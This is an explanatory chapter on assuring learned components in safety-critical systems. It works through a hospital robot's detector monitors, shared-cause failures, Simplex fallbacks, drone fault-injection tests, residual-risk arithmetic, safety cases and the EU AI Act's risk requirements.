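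A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Suppose the robot's monitor checks ten frames in each encounter and raises a false alarm in 1% of frames. If those alarms are independent, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, of encounters will include at least one. The monitor can also raise false alarms while the corridor is empty. *RAPT* uses a more practical measure, the share of anomalies a monitor catches when only one in 200 whole episodes has a false alarm.

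### Tests on runways and missed people

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 artificial pictures of runways, about 20% of which their network got wrong. One monitor checked the limits of the approach path, and another looked for unfamiliar pictures. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The published results are shares of all pictures. Dividing them by the shares of wrong and right answers gives these rates:

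| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach limits | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

Looking for unfamiliar pictures worked barely better than rejecting 19% of the pictures at random, which would also catch about 19% of the wrong answers. Checking the internal values caught about as many wrong answers with less than half the false alarms.

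The monitor for unfamiliar pictures seems much better on pictures that the team spoiled with fog, blur or noise, but with the heaviest noise it caught every wrong answer only by rejecting every picture. In light fog it did worse than chance, catching 37% of the wrong answers while rejecting 41% of the right ones. Dario and colleagues chose a simple method to illustrate the principle, and they argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare conditions. They concede that the monitors reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

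More sophisticated methods can have the same problem. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested monitors on the failure that matters most to the hospital, a detector that misses people. They used 2,693 everyday photographs and counted a photograph as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unsafe photograph as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 50%, and three established methods for finding unfamiliar input scored between 52.5% and 54.3%.

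Their own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's failures, scored 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal activity with that of a second, general-purpose vision network. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% with no monitor. The failure examples and the second network probably account for most of this gain, since a simpler design that used both reached 83.7%.

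This is strong evidence that engineers should train a monitor on failures to catch failures, but weaker evidence that such a monitor would save the crouching patient. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the pictures the monitor accepted. The pictures also contain four people on average, and a crowded picture is more likely to include at least one miss. A monitor could therefore score well partly by rejecting crowds, which wouldn't help in a corridor with one patient.

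The improvement was also much smaller on new kinds of picture, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather. With the same threshold, the share of people found in accepted pictures rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. In bad weather, probably the most realistic of these tests, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% for both familiar and new pictures in their conclusion, which contradicts their results. On sketches, one established method beat the new monitor, so looking for unfamiliar input may be more useful when the input is very strange.

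Such methods can score much higher. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* compares 15 of them in six test environments, and the best reaches an AUROC of 95.8% for recognising changed conditions, though not for predicting failures. The choice of test also affects the results. Judged by the pilot alone, the benefit of the paper's main idea would have looked about ten times as large.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual tests for object detectors measure how well a monitor picks out wrong entries on the detector's list, but don't penalize the monitor for missing an unknown object that the detector ignored completely. A monitor could do very well on such a test and never catch the kind of failure that injured the patient.

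### When one cause disables both

The robot's monitor fails to catch five of the detector's 100 misses per million encounters, provided that the causes of those misses don't also affect the monitor. If ten of the misses instead come from a cause that disables both, such as condensation on a shared lens, the monitor catches none of those ten. It still catches 95% of the other 90, missing 4.5, so the total rises to 14.5 uncaught misses per million encounters.

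If M is the number of misses, c is the share with a cause that also blinds the monitor, and d is the share of the remaining misses that the monitor catches, then the number E that escape is:

E = M × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − d)]

| Share caught (d) | Escapes with no shared cause | Escapes with 10% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 14.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

Even a perfect monitor can't reduce the escapes below ten. Halving the shared causes to 5% and keeping the original monitor would reduce them to 9.75, so the makers would gain slightly more from a separate lens than from perfecting the monitor.

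They also need to know how testers arrived at the 95% figure. If testers measured it on a fair sample of real misses, the shared causes are already included and only five misses go undetected. But real misses are rare, so testers may instead create artificial ones in a laboratory by deleting people from the detector's list. The lens there is clean, and the test includes none of the shared causes.

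A monitor that runs as a separate program on the same computer as the detector can fail along with it. An overheated processor could delay both programs, and a loose camera cable would leave both without pictures. To be independent, the monitor needs its own sensor, power supply and processor, and it shouldn't rely on the detector to tell it where to look. If the monitor is also a learned component, it needs different training pictures from the detector's. Both sets can still lack the same postures if both teams worked from a description of the ward that didn't mention posture.

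A laser scanner that reacts to anything solid would give the robot a fairly independent check. It needs no training pictures, so a crouching patient is no harder to find as long as the beam is low enough. If the scanner detects something solid 2 m ahead and the detector's list is empty, the monitor raises an alarm. Many of these alarms will come from laundry carts, which the robot should also avoid. The scanner has blind spots too, since a beam at knee height passes over someone lying on the floor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes a more formal version of this arrangement for autonomous vehicles, which pairs a learned component with a verifiable safety layer.

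The camera and scanner could still fail together. A cleaner with a wet cloth might smear both, much as one rinse let water into two sensors on the A320. The makers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure in maintenance and installation as well as in design.

The hospital is unlikely to discover shared causes quickly from experience. At 200 encounters a day, the improved detector misses about seven people a year. If 10% of misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor, there is a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that a year will pass without one. When one does occur, the monitor raises no alarm, so the hospital will learn of the miss only if someone sees it or gets hurt.

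## Bringing the system to a safe state

A monitor's alarm protects a patient only if the robot responds to it. The hospital robot therefore needs a planned response for when the scanner finds a solid object that the detector has missed. Its makers choose a safe state, the condition that triggers the move to it, and a component simple enough to trust, which takes control and carries out the manoeuvre. The robot then stays in the safe state until a stated condition is met or a person allows it to restart.

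### Choosing the safe state

A robot should stop for a person in its path but get out of an emergency team's way, so no single state is safe in every situation. Its makers have to choose a safe state for each hazard in each kind of place.

Driverless cars have the same problem. Their usual fallback is to slow down, pull over and stop, which assumes that the traffic around them can adapt to a stationary car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 publicly reported incidents, most involving vehicles that stopped in a bad place. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered it away. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in traffic lanes in one neighbourhood and couldn't clear the road. The list is good evidence that a cautious stop can do harm, but it doesn't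 show how often this happens, since nobody reports the stops that prevented a collision.

Moving to a better place can also do harm. In another of the incidents, a driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop, but the car must have been moving to drag the pedestrian. So if the hospital robot touches a person, it should stay where it is until somebody has checked underneath, even if it is blocking a door. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers this concern in its definition of a fail-safe response, which requires the vehicle to reach its final condition in a finite time and stay within its safety limits all the way there.

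### The time available

A fallback works only if it finishes before the harm would occur:

detection time + reaction time + manoeuvre time < time to harm

Detection time runs from the start of the problem to the alarm, and reaction time runs from the alarm to the start of the manoeuvre. ISO 26262 defines a similar limit, the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from a fault to the hazardous event it could cause if no safety mechanism acted.

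The robot takes 1 s and 0.75 m to brake from 1.5 m/s. If a person is standing 4 m away, it would reach them in 2.67 s without braking, so the condition leaves 1.67 s for detection and reaction. That is slightly too strict, because it ignores the fact that the robot covers less ground while it is slowing down. For an exact answer, the makers can work with distances. If D is the distance to the person, v the robot's speed, a its braking rate and u the speed at which the person walks towards it, the longest delay t before braking must start is:

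t = (D − v²/2a − uv/a) ÷ (v + u)

The second term is the robot's braking distance, and the third is how far the person walks while it brakes.

| Person 4 m ahead | Time to collision without braking | Longest delay before braking |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 2.67 s | 2.17 s |
| Walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 0.58 s |

A person walking towards the robot reduces the available time by nearly three quarters. At ten frames a second, the detector has about five frames to find them, and fewer after allowing for the brakes' response time.

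The formula also shows that the scanner alarm, which goes off when something solid is 2 m ahead, can go off too late. Suppose the scanner and brakes together take 0.3 s to respond. The robot then stops well short of a crouching patient, but it is still moving at about 0.9 m/s when it meets someone walking towards it. To stop in time for both, it would have to react at 3.15 m. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s would reduce that distance to 1.2 m.

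### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers often use the Simplex architecture to bring a system to a safe state. A high-performance controller does the normal work, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A second, safe controller can do much less, but engineers can verify it. A monitor switches control between the two. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

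The safe controller doesn't have to be able to do the other controller's job, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. The hospital robot's safe controller needs to read the scanner and work the brakes, but it doesn't need to find a ward or recognise a wheelchair, so its program can be short enough for a reviewer to check every line.

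The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Nesti and colleagues tested this on a motor-driven pendulum that has to stay upright. If the pole leans too far, the safe controller can't bring it back, so they calculated a range of positions and speeds from which it can always recover, and made the monitor switch before the pendulum left that range. Equations that covered every danger were harder to write for a small rover, so they set limits on values such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, much like the hospital robot's 3.15 m limit.

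In both experiments, the fallback reportedly prevented faults caused by the learned controller. The two controllers ran on one chip, in compartments kept separate by software. Sharing a chip saves weight and power, and the separation protects the safe controller from a crash or cyber-attack in the learned controller's compartment. An overheated chip could still disable both controllers.

The design depends heavily on its monitor, because the safe controller takes over only if the monitor detects the danger. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can also make a system unstable. Suppose the robot stops whenever something is within 1.2 m and starts again as soon as nothing is. A patient who sways slightly at that distance would make it repeatedly lurch forward and brake. The makers can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for restarting, such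 as nothing within 2 m for two seconds. After a stop caused by a fault, the robot should wait for a technician, because a clear corridor doesn't mean the fault has been repaired.

Some designs have several fallbacks in a row. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a car planning a lane change first checks whether its plan could conflict with the worst movements other traffic might make. If a fast vehicle is too close behind in the other lane, the car stays in its own. If its later options fail too, it can follow a fail-safe path worked out in advance, and its last resort is an emergency stop. The software doesn't verify that stop because no alternative remains, so the car relies on its least-checked fallback just when the designers' other assumptions have failed.

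Engineers can prove that software always picks the right fallback for a given fault. *Contingency Planning* describes such a proof for a vehicle that switches to a safe-stop planner when satellite positioning fails. The proof covers only the choice of plan, and it is still difficult to validate how a real car moves during a high-speed emergency stop.

### Systems that can't just stop

An aircraft in flight can't shut down and wait for help, because its nearest safe state is on a runway that may be an hour away. Until it lands, it needs lift, steering, electrical power and a way to determine its position. Those functions have to be fail-operational, or at least fail-degraded, even if the overall response to a failure is to end the flight.

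NASA applies the same reasoning in *HR-39*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft. If losing a function would be catastrophic, the spacecraft must be able to maintain that function without help from Earth. NASA also advises designers to allow for a crew that is absent or incapacitated.

The usual method of keeping a function going is **redundancy**, which means having more than one way to perform it. A second motor can take over from one that burns out, but a second copy of the same program will usually fail in the same way on the same input. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants, systematic software faults shared by identical copies are the dominant common-cause concern in digital control systems. The established defence is to use different designs, but this costs more, and both designs can still fail if they share a faulty requirement.

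**Degraded operation** needs less spare equipment. In the steer-by-wire example, the remaining motor may supply only part of the required torque. Stolte and colleagues count the steering as fail-degraded if that is still enough to drive the car safely, though the rest of the car may have to adapt, for instance by slowing down. However, degraded operation can go on too long. After getting home on one working steering motor, the owner may be tempted to drive to work the next day with no spare left. A limit on time or distance would prevent this.

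### The mine-inspection drone

The mine-inspection drone that Farrell and colleagues describe can't safely stop where it is either. A pilot flies it through newly blasted tunnels that are too dangerous for people. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the drone loses its radio link, landing on the spot could damage it on the rough floor, and nobody could go in to fetch it. Its lithium battery could also catch fire and ignite methane or coal dust. The safe state is therefore on the ground at its starting point, and the drone has to fly there by itself.

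The team's first version recorded the pilot's commands and played them back in reverse. This takes longer than flying straight home, but the outward route was clear a few minutes earlier. Falling rocks may have blocked it since, and draughts and dust in the rotors can make the drone drift off that route. If it drifted 5 cm sideways for every metre, it would be 5 m off course after 100 m, enough to take it from the middle of the main corridor into the wall.

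The team therefore required the drone to find its position from reflective markers on the roof and to steer around new obstacles. If it can't find a way home, it has to fly to the nearest marker and hover. If the radio link hasn't come back by the end of the permitted flight time, the drone lands there. The markers are only in the main corridor, so landing near one at least keeps the drone out of the blasted tunnels. Hovering gives the link time to recover, but it isn't a safe state, because flights can last only about 15 minutes.

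The simulations helped find mistakes, such as a logic error in the model of the drone's software that at first stopped the drone from reversing the commands at all. But the simulated tunnel walls had no collision detection, identical runs gave different results, and the software didn't yet include the markers, the obstacle avoidance or the hovering. Ryan and colleagues conclude that such simulations help early design but may provide only limited assurance for a finished drone.

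### A lay-by for the robot

The hospital can solve most of its doorway problem by marking out lay-bys along the corridor, say 20 m apart, where a parked robot blocks neither doors nor traffic. The robot's safe state becomes standing in a lay-by with its brakes on. It still brakes for people on the way, but it then continues to the lay-by instead of staying in the middle of the corridor.

The robot waits in the last lay-by before the doorway until the emergency alarm is silent and the way to the next lay-by is clear. An **interlock** can enforce this. It is a device that blocks an action until a condition holds, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. The robot's interlock must block only its departure from the lay-by. If it cut power to the motors whenever the alarm sounded, it would trap a robot that was already in the doorway. Interlocks also depend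 on a working sensor, and people tend to bypass inconvenient ones by taping over the switch.

If something fails on the way, the robot goes to the nearest lay-by at 0.5 m/s. As long as it can drive in both directions, that is at most 10 m away and takes up to 20 seconds. The basic robot needed only its brakes to reach a safe state, but this one needs much more for those 20 seconds:

| What fails | Response | What has to keep working |
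|---|---|---|
| Detector | Drives slowly to a lay-by | Scanner, position-finding, motors, steering, brakes |
| One of two drive motors | Drives slowly to a lay-by | The other motor and everything else in the first row |
| Scanner | Stops and calls for help | Brakes, radio, staff |
| Main power | Springs apply the brakes | Brake-release handle, staff |

The last two failures can still leave the robot across the door. The makers could add a second scanner and a backup battery, although each is one more part to maintain. A doctor could also run into the robot's path during the second or two it takes to cross the doorway. For these cases, staff need the release handle so they can push the robot clear.

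The robot also shouldn't leave a lay-by unless it is likely to reach the next one. Most run-time checks for driverless cars cover only immediate dangers such as a collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead checks whether a command leaves the car able to complete its later checkpoints within its remaining budget. For the robot, that could mean checking the battery before each departure.

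The robot can't pull into a lay-by if a bed is parked there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish the fallback claimed for a vehicle's design from the one the vehicle can achieve in a particular scene, for example when the hard shoulder is blocked. If tests in a given setting fall far short of the claim, they would reject it for that setting unless the makers change the design or restrict where the vehicle operates. The hospital could do either, by fitting a sensor in each lay-by or by not running the robot while porters are moving beds.

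### Handing over to a person

Nobody can take control of a robot within 0.58 s of an alarm on their phone, so a person can help only if the robot is already stationary or has plenty of time. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) puts human help last in a sequence of four responses. The robot first brakes. If that doesn't work, it backs up to the last position from which it had a safe option, then searches more widely for a new plan, and finally asks someone to drive it remotely. This order suits robots that can safely brake anywhere in their operating conditions. The hospital robot can't brake safely in the doorway, so it might need to call a nurse as soon as it stops there.

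Remote help can be slow. Tandon and colleagues point out that emergency crews work in seconds, while overriding a driverless car requires remote assistance or another form of escalation. One cause can also stop many vehicles at once. If a single operator needed two minutes for each of ten stranded robotaxis, the last would block the street for 20 minutes. The fault that makes help necessary may also prevent it, as when the mine drone loses contact with its pilot.

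A nurse standing next to the robot avoids most of these delays. She still has to know that the handle exists, which way to push it, and that the robot won't restart while she is holding it.

### Testing the fallback by injecting faults

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault and watch what the system does. In *Aloft*, Imrie, Howard and colleagues (2024) used this method to test a second version of the return-to-home function, which follows waypoints on a map made during the survey. They cut the simulated drone's radio link and measured how long it took to get home. The drone took 35.1 s in an empty mine and 57.35 s when its camera detected a person. It slows down when it detects someone and stays slow for the rest of the flight, since the person may still be nearby but out of view. This precaution is sensible, but it uses battery power that the drone may need.

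Imrie and colleagues present these as sample runs and don't give a success rate. Even if both count as successes, they say little about how reliable the function is. If a fallback succeeds in all n of n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n):

| Tests, all successful | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 300 | 99% |
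| 3,000 | 99.9% |

Shinde and colleagues want makers to report this kind of lower limit instead of a bare success rate, together with the fault, the surroundings and the number of tests. They also want records of how long detection took, when the manoeuvre began and ended, and where the vehicle stopped. An engineer needs these measurements to check the timing condition. The proposal is a framework, though, and includes no test results.

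At York, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, injected three other faults into the same simulated drone:

- They delayed the detection of people by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down.
- They sent it a false collision signal every 20 seconds, and it hit a wall.
- They increased the threshold for deciding that it had reached its goal, and it took a wrong course and crashed.

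The drone handled none of the three faults safely. This was partly intended, because the team wanted to check whether their test system would detect violations, and it detected all three. They had also defined 32 situations by combining five conditions, such as darkness and the presence of a person. In total darkness, the drone crashed into a bar without any injected fault.

The York team chose its faults using guidewords such as "late" and "more". This is more systematic than guessing, but testers still won't test for situations they don't think of, such as a bed in the lay-by.

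### When the robot stops too often

A common objection to these precautions is that a robot that keeps falling back is useless, and that its users will soon find a way to switch the fallback off. *Calibrated Predictive Safety* accepts that frequent fallbacks make a robot useless, and asks developers to report how often a robot falls back as well as how often it collides. The concern that users will disable the fallback is also realistic, since Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking in the Tempe car.

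Staff can easily cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive fallback by switching it off. Suppose a sensitive monitor catches 95% of the detector's misses, but nurses get so tired of its alarms that they turn it off a fifth of the time. It then catches only 76% overall. A less sensitive monitor that catches 85% would protect more patients if nurses always left it on. False alarms can also cause harm directly, as the York drone's collision with the wall suggests.

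The best response is to make false alarms less disruptive. The robot could slow to 0.5 m/s when the scanner finds something unexpected 3.5 m ahead, and stop only within 1.2 m of it. A false alarm that slows the robot for 5 m would delay it by about seven seconds. Two of these a day would barely delay lunch, so nobody would have a reason to use the switch. Designers can also reduce the number of fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions a variant called Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one so that the system switches less often.

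These measures help only if the robot usually works. If its detector is so poor that the scanner has to intervene every few metres, the robot will be very slow, and the hospital would be better off using a porter.

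## Estimating the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it

The monitor, the safe controller and the lay-bys make the hospital robot less likely to hurt anyone, but it will still fail to detect a few people. The hospital needs an estimate of this residual risk before deciding whether to accept it. Suppose the hospital now runs three robots, which together encounter people 200,000 times a year.

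### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is the quickest way to combine likelihood and severity. A team chooses a row for how often it expects a harm and a column for how bad the harm would be, then reads the rating from the cell. The hospital's matrix might look like this:

| How often | Bruise | Broken bone | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Medium | High | High |
| Once in 1 to 10 years | Low | Medium | High |
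| Less than once in 10 years | Low | Low | Medium |

The hospital then ties each rating to a decision. For example, a ward manager may accept a low risk, but only the board may accept a medium one, and nobody may accept a high one. Kapusta and colleagues mention that US military safety engineers routinely use such matrices. They are popular partly because a nurse, an engineer and a finance director can fill one in together in an afternoon, with hardly any data.

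Risks in the same band can differ greatly. A broken bone every 14 months gets the same rating as one every nine years, although it is nearly eight times as frequent. The matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a broken bone does 20 times as much harm as a bruise. One broken bone every 11 years then does as much harm as 1.8 bruises a year, but the matrix rates it low and rates 1.1 bruises a year as medium.

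A team can also lower a rating without making anything safer, by splitting one hazard into several. If the robots break someone's bone once in eight years, the rating is medium. But the team could list collisions with people who are crouching, lying down, on crutches and in wheelchairs as four separate hazards. If the four are equally common, each breaks a bone once in 32 years, and all four ratings are low. The team should rate the total risk as well as each separate hazard.

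### Expected frequencies

Calculating a frequency avoids the wide bands. Per million encounters, 5 misses go undetected if the monitor shares no cause of failure with the detector, and 14.5 if a tenth of the detector's misses come from a shared cause. At 200,000 encounters a year, that is 1 or 2.9 undetected misses a year.

An undetected miss doesn't always injure someone, because the person may step aside. The fault tree assumed that 5% of people fail to step aside, but the figure was 80% for people crouching with their backs to the robot.

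| Undetected misses | Collisions if 5% don't step aside | Collisions if 80% don't step aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | One in 20 years | One in 15 months |
| 2.9 a year | One in 7 years | 2.3 a year |

The share of people who step aside changes the result by a factor of 16, and the shared causes by a factor of about three. The hospital would therefore learn more from watching how the people the detector misses react to a robot than from getting a more exact figure for the monitor.

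A collision doesn't always cause a serious injury either. If a quarter of collisions break a bone, the estimates range from one broken bone every 80 years to one about every 21 months. On the hospital's matrix, that range is low to medium risk.

An expected frequency can look more certain than it is. The figure of one collision in 20 years depends on the guess that 5% of people stay where they are. It is also an average, so a first year without a collision proves little. If the robots have an expected 0.8 collisions a year, and collisions happen independently, there is a 45% chance (e^−0.8) that a year will pass without one.

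The figures above also cover only one hazard, a robot hitting someone it has failed to detect. They leave out all others, including a robot blocking the resuscitation room, which could cause a death without hitting anyone.

### How much testing a low rate takes

The figure of 5 per million comes from multiplying other estimates. Testers could check it directly by running the robots and counting the people that both the detector and the monitor miss.

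Suppose they see none in n encounters. If the encounters are independent and the true rate is p, this has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the drone's fallback tests, the limit is the p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, after n clean encounters the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 5 per million, they need 600,000 clean encounters (3 ÷ 0.000005), which would take this fleet three years.

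If they do see a miss, they can continue the test, but it becomes longer:

| Undetected misses seen | Upper limit on the rate | Encounters needed to show 5 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 600,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | About 950,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | About 1,260,000 |

Even a good robot will probably fail the 600,000-encounter test. If its true rate is exactly 5 misses per million encounters, it will average three misses over the test and have only a 5% chance of none. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate nearly 30 times lower than the one its makers want to demonstrate.

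The testers would also need separate cameras and people to check the video, because the robot's own records don't show these misses. Checking the video at ten seconds per encounter would take nearly 1,700 hours.

Assessing the parts separately requires much less testing. The testers need 30,000 encounters without a miss to show that the detector misses fewer than 100 people per million, and about 60 misses, all caught, to show that the monitor catches at least 95%. Multiplying the two limits, 100 per million and 5%, gives 5 per million again. But if the 60 misses are artificial and leave out the shared causes, the testers could estimate 5 per million for a robot whose real rate is 14.5 per million.

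### Updates and changed conditions

The 600,000 encounters are evidence about the software that was running at the time. Retraining the detector can introduce new misses, so the count has to start again. With an update every three months, the fleet completes only 50,000 encounters with each version. A clean record then shows only that the rate is below 60 per million, which is 12 times the target.

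The makers can reuse some of this evidence by running the new detector on video from the old encounters, which would reveal any people the old version found and the new one misses. This is a weaker test than driving because a robot that brakes at different moments would also have recorded different video.

Changed surroundings can have a larger effect than an update. Suppose all the undetected misses involve crouching people, who make up one encounter in 1,000. At a rate of 5 per million, the robot then overlooks one crouching person in 200. If the hospital sends the same robot, with the same software, to a children's ward where one encounter in 50 is with a crouching child or parent, the rate rises to 100 per million.

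The formula also counts every encounter as new evidence. If a robot passes the same patient in the same chair ten times in a morning, the ten encounters provide little more evidence than one. If the whole test repeats encounters this way, the 600,000 encounters count as 60,000, and the limit rises to 50 per million.

Kapusta and colleagues therefore want developers to reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever somebody identifies a possible new risk. They expect retraining to be a common change. The hospital should probably treat the move to a children's ward as a major change too.

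### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The hospital cannot determine by testing how many broken bones are too many. The hospital and the manufacturer also face different numbers. At the higher rate, one hospital can expect 2.9 undetected misses a year, but if the manufacturer has sold the same fleet to fifty hospitals, it can expect 145. Patients bear most of the risk, and usually nobody asks them whether they accept it.

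One common way to decide is to compare the robot's risk with that of whatever it replaces. Suppose porters with trolleys, doing the same work, break someone's bone once every five years. The most optimistic estimate for the robots (one broken bone in 80 years) would be a clear improvement, and the most pessimistic (one every 21 months) would be much worse.

Regulators can also set limits. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has suggested that a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year is generally intolerable for members of the public, and that one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Suppose one collision in 100 kills the patient, and 5,000 patients a year pass through the robots' corridors. The risk per patient is then between 0.1 and nearly 5 in a million. The lower figure is broadly acceptable, but the higher one falls between the two limits.

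In that middle zone, British practice requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, or **ALARP**. An organisation must take a further precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, this test requires a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it saves.

Suppose a separate lens for the monitor costs £1,500 per robot, lasts five years, and halves the shared causes. The rate of undetected misses falls from 14.5 to 9.75 per million, so the fleet has about 4.75 fewer over the five years. The hospital pays between £4,700 and £76,000 for each broken bone it prevents, depending on how many people step aside. Neither figure seems grossly disproportionate when the bone may be a frail patient's hip, so the hospital should buy the lenses.

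Providing an attendant for every robot would cost £100,000 a year for the fleet. Even if the attendants prevented every broken bone, that would be between about £260,000 and £4 million for each one prevented, and the hospital would have little reason to use robots instead of porters.

A weakness of ALARP is that the organisation that would pay for a precaution often does the calculations itself. A hospital that doesn't want to buy lenses can assume that nearly everyone steps aside, so someone else needs to be able to see its assumptions.

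### Safety cases

A safety case sets out those assumptions. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The makers might start with the claim that the robots are acceptably safe in the hospital's corridors, then divide it into smaller claims, such as "the robot stops for people in its path" and "the robot doesn't obstruct emergency teams". They would support each claim with evidence, such as test results, and explain why it is enough.

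A reviewer can trace the argument from each claim to its evidence and look for a step that fails. For the first claim, the makers may cite 600,000 encounters without an undetected miss. The reviewer can ask how they would have known about one. If their only record was the robot's own log, those encounters give the claim almost no support, because the log would not show a miss that the robot failed to detect.

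The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is a well-known critic on this point. An engineer whose job is to argue that a robot is safe will look for and find reasons why it is safe, but will probably miss hazards she would have found by looking for ways it could hurt someone.

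The loss of a British Nimrod in 2006 supports the criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed serious dangers.

But the inquiry recommended keeping safety cases, making them shorter, and having people who knew the aircraft write them. Defenders also point out that an engineer who fills in a checklist or a risk matrix can be just as biased, and that a written argument at least gives a critic something to challenge. That reply is fair only if someone does challenge the argument, so the hospital could pay an independent engineer to look for the weakest claim and require the makers to list known objections to their own argument. There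 is little direct evidence on whether systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar systems without them.

### A framework for US defence

Kapusta and colleagues' framework for the US Department of Defense centres on the same kind of argument, which they call an **assurance case**. Kapusta works at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, and most of the other authors work for the department. The framework adapts ideas for military use from a separate MITRE process published in 2024.

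The main claim is broader than safety because developers have to show that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, as long as it operates within its defined scope. Harm includes damage to property, the environment, society and the mission. A hospital using the framework would therefore have to consider delayed meals as well as injuries such as broken wrists.

The process has three phases, which the robot's makers could apply like this:

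| Phase | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Describe the system and its foreseeable misuse, state the claims, and plan the evidence and its review | Claim that the robot stops for people in adult wards |
| Establish | Test, correct problems and test again until the stakeholders accept the case | Find the gap in the training pictures and retrain |
| Maintain | Monitor the system, collect feedback, control versions and reassess after changes | Reopen the case before using the robot on a children's ward |

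Kapusta and colleagues want one case to cover safety, cybersecurity, performance and law, because separate reviews can each miss a problem that involves more than one of these areas. For example, a safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that an attacker could make it move dangerously by placing a specially made pattern in front of its camera.

The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Developers have to establish how stakeholders will judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the system counts as assured once those stakeholders have enough confidence in it and accept the assurance case. "Assured" therefore describes the stakeholders' opinion of the system, which can be wrong. Stakeholders must review the case, but the framework doesn't prescribe specific roles, so it doesn't require anyone to argue against the case.

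That omission matters because the department also wants to field AI faster, and confirmation bias is most harmful when a programme is rushed. Kapusta and colleagues reasonably expect to save time through clear requirements and by reusing existing test reports. They describe the steps only at a high level, acknowledge that practical use needs more detail, and report no trial on a real system.

### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

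In the European Union, deciding whether to accept residual risk is becoming a legal duty for some systems. The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI. This category includes certain uses, such as marking exams, and AI safety components in regulated products that need an outside assessment. A component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The robot's detector would meet that part of the definition.

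Article 9 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell such systems, to run a risk management system. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The second requirement closes the loophole in the risk matrix, because a provider that splits one medium risk into four low ones must still judge the total.

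The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and also inform the people who will use the system. The robot's makers therefore couldn't leave a known gap in the training pictures and rely on a warning in the manual.

An earlier draft of the EU AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, which is stricter than "technically feasible". The newer wording still differs from ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. However, Article 9(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, which may allow cost to be considered. The Act gives no number for an acceptable risk. Providers first judge whether a risk is acceptable, and regulators can challenge their judgement.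 The legal analysis *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* argues that further guidance is needed to keep such safeguards effective as technology changes.

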